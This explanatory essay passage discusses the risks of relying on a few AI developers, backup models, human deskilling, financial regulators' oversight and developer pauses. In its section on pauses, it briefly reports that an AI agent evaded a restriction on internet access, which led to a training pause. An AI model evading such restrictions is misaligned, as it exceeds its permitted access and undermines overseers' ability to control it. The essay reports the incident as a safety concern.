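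Some public and charitable money supports different basic approaches to building AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million, to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners announced £15 million in 2025 for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Such research could provide an alternative if the usual approach proves unsafe, but a research project cannot quickly replace a widely used model.

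The shortage of people who can test AI is also a reason to concentrate on one well-tested approach. Suppose each approach starts with one serious hidden flaw, and every 50 researchers who study it halve the chance that the flaw goes unnoticed. With 100 researchers on a single approach, the flaw survives 25 per cent of the time. With 50 on each of two approaches, each flaw survives half the time. The chance that both survive is still 25 per cent, but the chance that at least one survives triples to 75 per cent.

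This example assumes that later researchers are as useful as earlier ones. If they mostly repeat the same tests, moving some researchers to a second approach takes little away from the first and makes total failure less likely. That seems plausible for unforeseen flaws, because researchers with the same assumptions may all miss them.

### Whether more developers would make AI safer

An additional developer of the most capable models gives customers another possible backup, but it is also another company that could cause a disaster. If a single failure is enough to do the harm, having more developers is dangerous, just as it is dangerous to keep copies of a secret in several databases.

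Suppose each developer has a small chance $p$ of causing a disaster, and a rival's systems or warnings would prevent it with probability $g$. With two developers, the total chance is roughly

$$2p(1-g)$$

This is lower than $p$ only if $g$ is more than a half. The second developer therefore has to be both reasonably safe and good at preventing its rival's accidents. Competition may also increase $p$ if it makes developers hurry.

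Nobody has measured $g$. Developers learn from one another's mistakes, but the review Anthropic began after the attack on Hugging Face found incidents that had already happened. Having rival developers protects better against faults that develop slowly or cause small accidents first than against a sudden disaster.

This argument is only about safety. A single developer would have great power over its customers and perhaps over governments, which is a separate reason to want several developers.

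### Switching models and keeping human skills

A backup model limits the damage only if an organization can switch to it quickly. Staff may have to rewrite their instructions to the model, retest the software that depends on it and get a regulator's approval. Suppose a faulty model costs a company £100,000 a week and staff take two weeks to notice. If switching then takes ten weeks, the company loses £1.2 million. If it has already prepared a backup and can switch in one week, it loses £300,000. With a 5 per cent chance of such a fault each year, preparation is worth up to £45,000 a year.

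If a company sent a small share of its everyday work to a backup AI model, it would learn whether the backup still works. Staff would also have a second set of answers to compare, which may help them notice a fault sooner. But if both models were built using the same approach, the company may still have nothing reliable to switch to.

People can provide a more independent fallback, as long as they keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads may explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that a hospital which relies on doctors as its backup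 should have them do some examinations without AI.

### What financial regulators are doing

Financial regulators have begun to study dependence on shared AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey that drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI, but few collected data on whether AI might make firms' market decisions move together.

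The board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI for critical functions. It also noted that some large technology companies now sell both AI models and the computing power to run them. A bank that buys both from one company may find it harder to switch. The board suggested that regulators track how easily firms could replace their AI suppliers.

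The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) set out its Financial Policy Committee's view of AI in the financial system. A year later, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could increase rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank is working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might all buy or sell together, which could be dangerous even if each agent's decision were sensible on its own.

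The UK also has a legal regime for "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud providers under it by the end of 2026. Breeden said the Treasury had not designated any company by April. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", and a minister said she expected the first decisions during the year (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

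Designation would let regulators oversee a supplier that many banks share, but it would not give those banks an alternative. It is also better suited to outages than to bad advice. If a model keeps running but gives every bank the same wrong estimate of risk, regulators may see no disruption until the losses appear.

### Pauses and withheld releases

Developers showed in 2026 that they can pause work on a model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training intended for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent evaded a restriction on internet access. That month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk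 training for several weeks.

Holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that hospitals and banks use every day, because no customer depends on the unreleased model. Pauses before release are therefore weak evidence of whether society could quickly stop using a model after finding a serious fault.

Having several AI developers makes it easier for customers to manage without one of them, but harder to stop the whole industry. If a fault affected only OpenAI's models, competitors such as Anthropic and Google could serve its customers while it fixed the problem. But if the fault came from an approach all three companies shared, they would all have to stop, and each would have a commercial reason to wait for the others to stop first.
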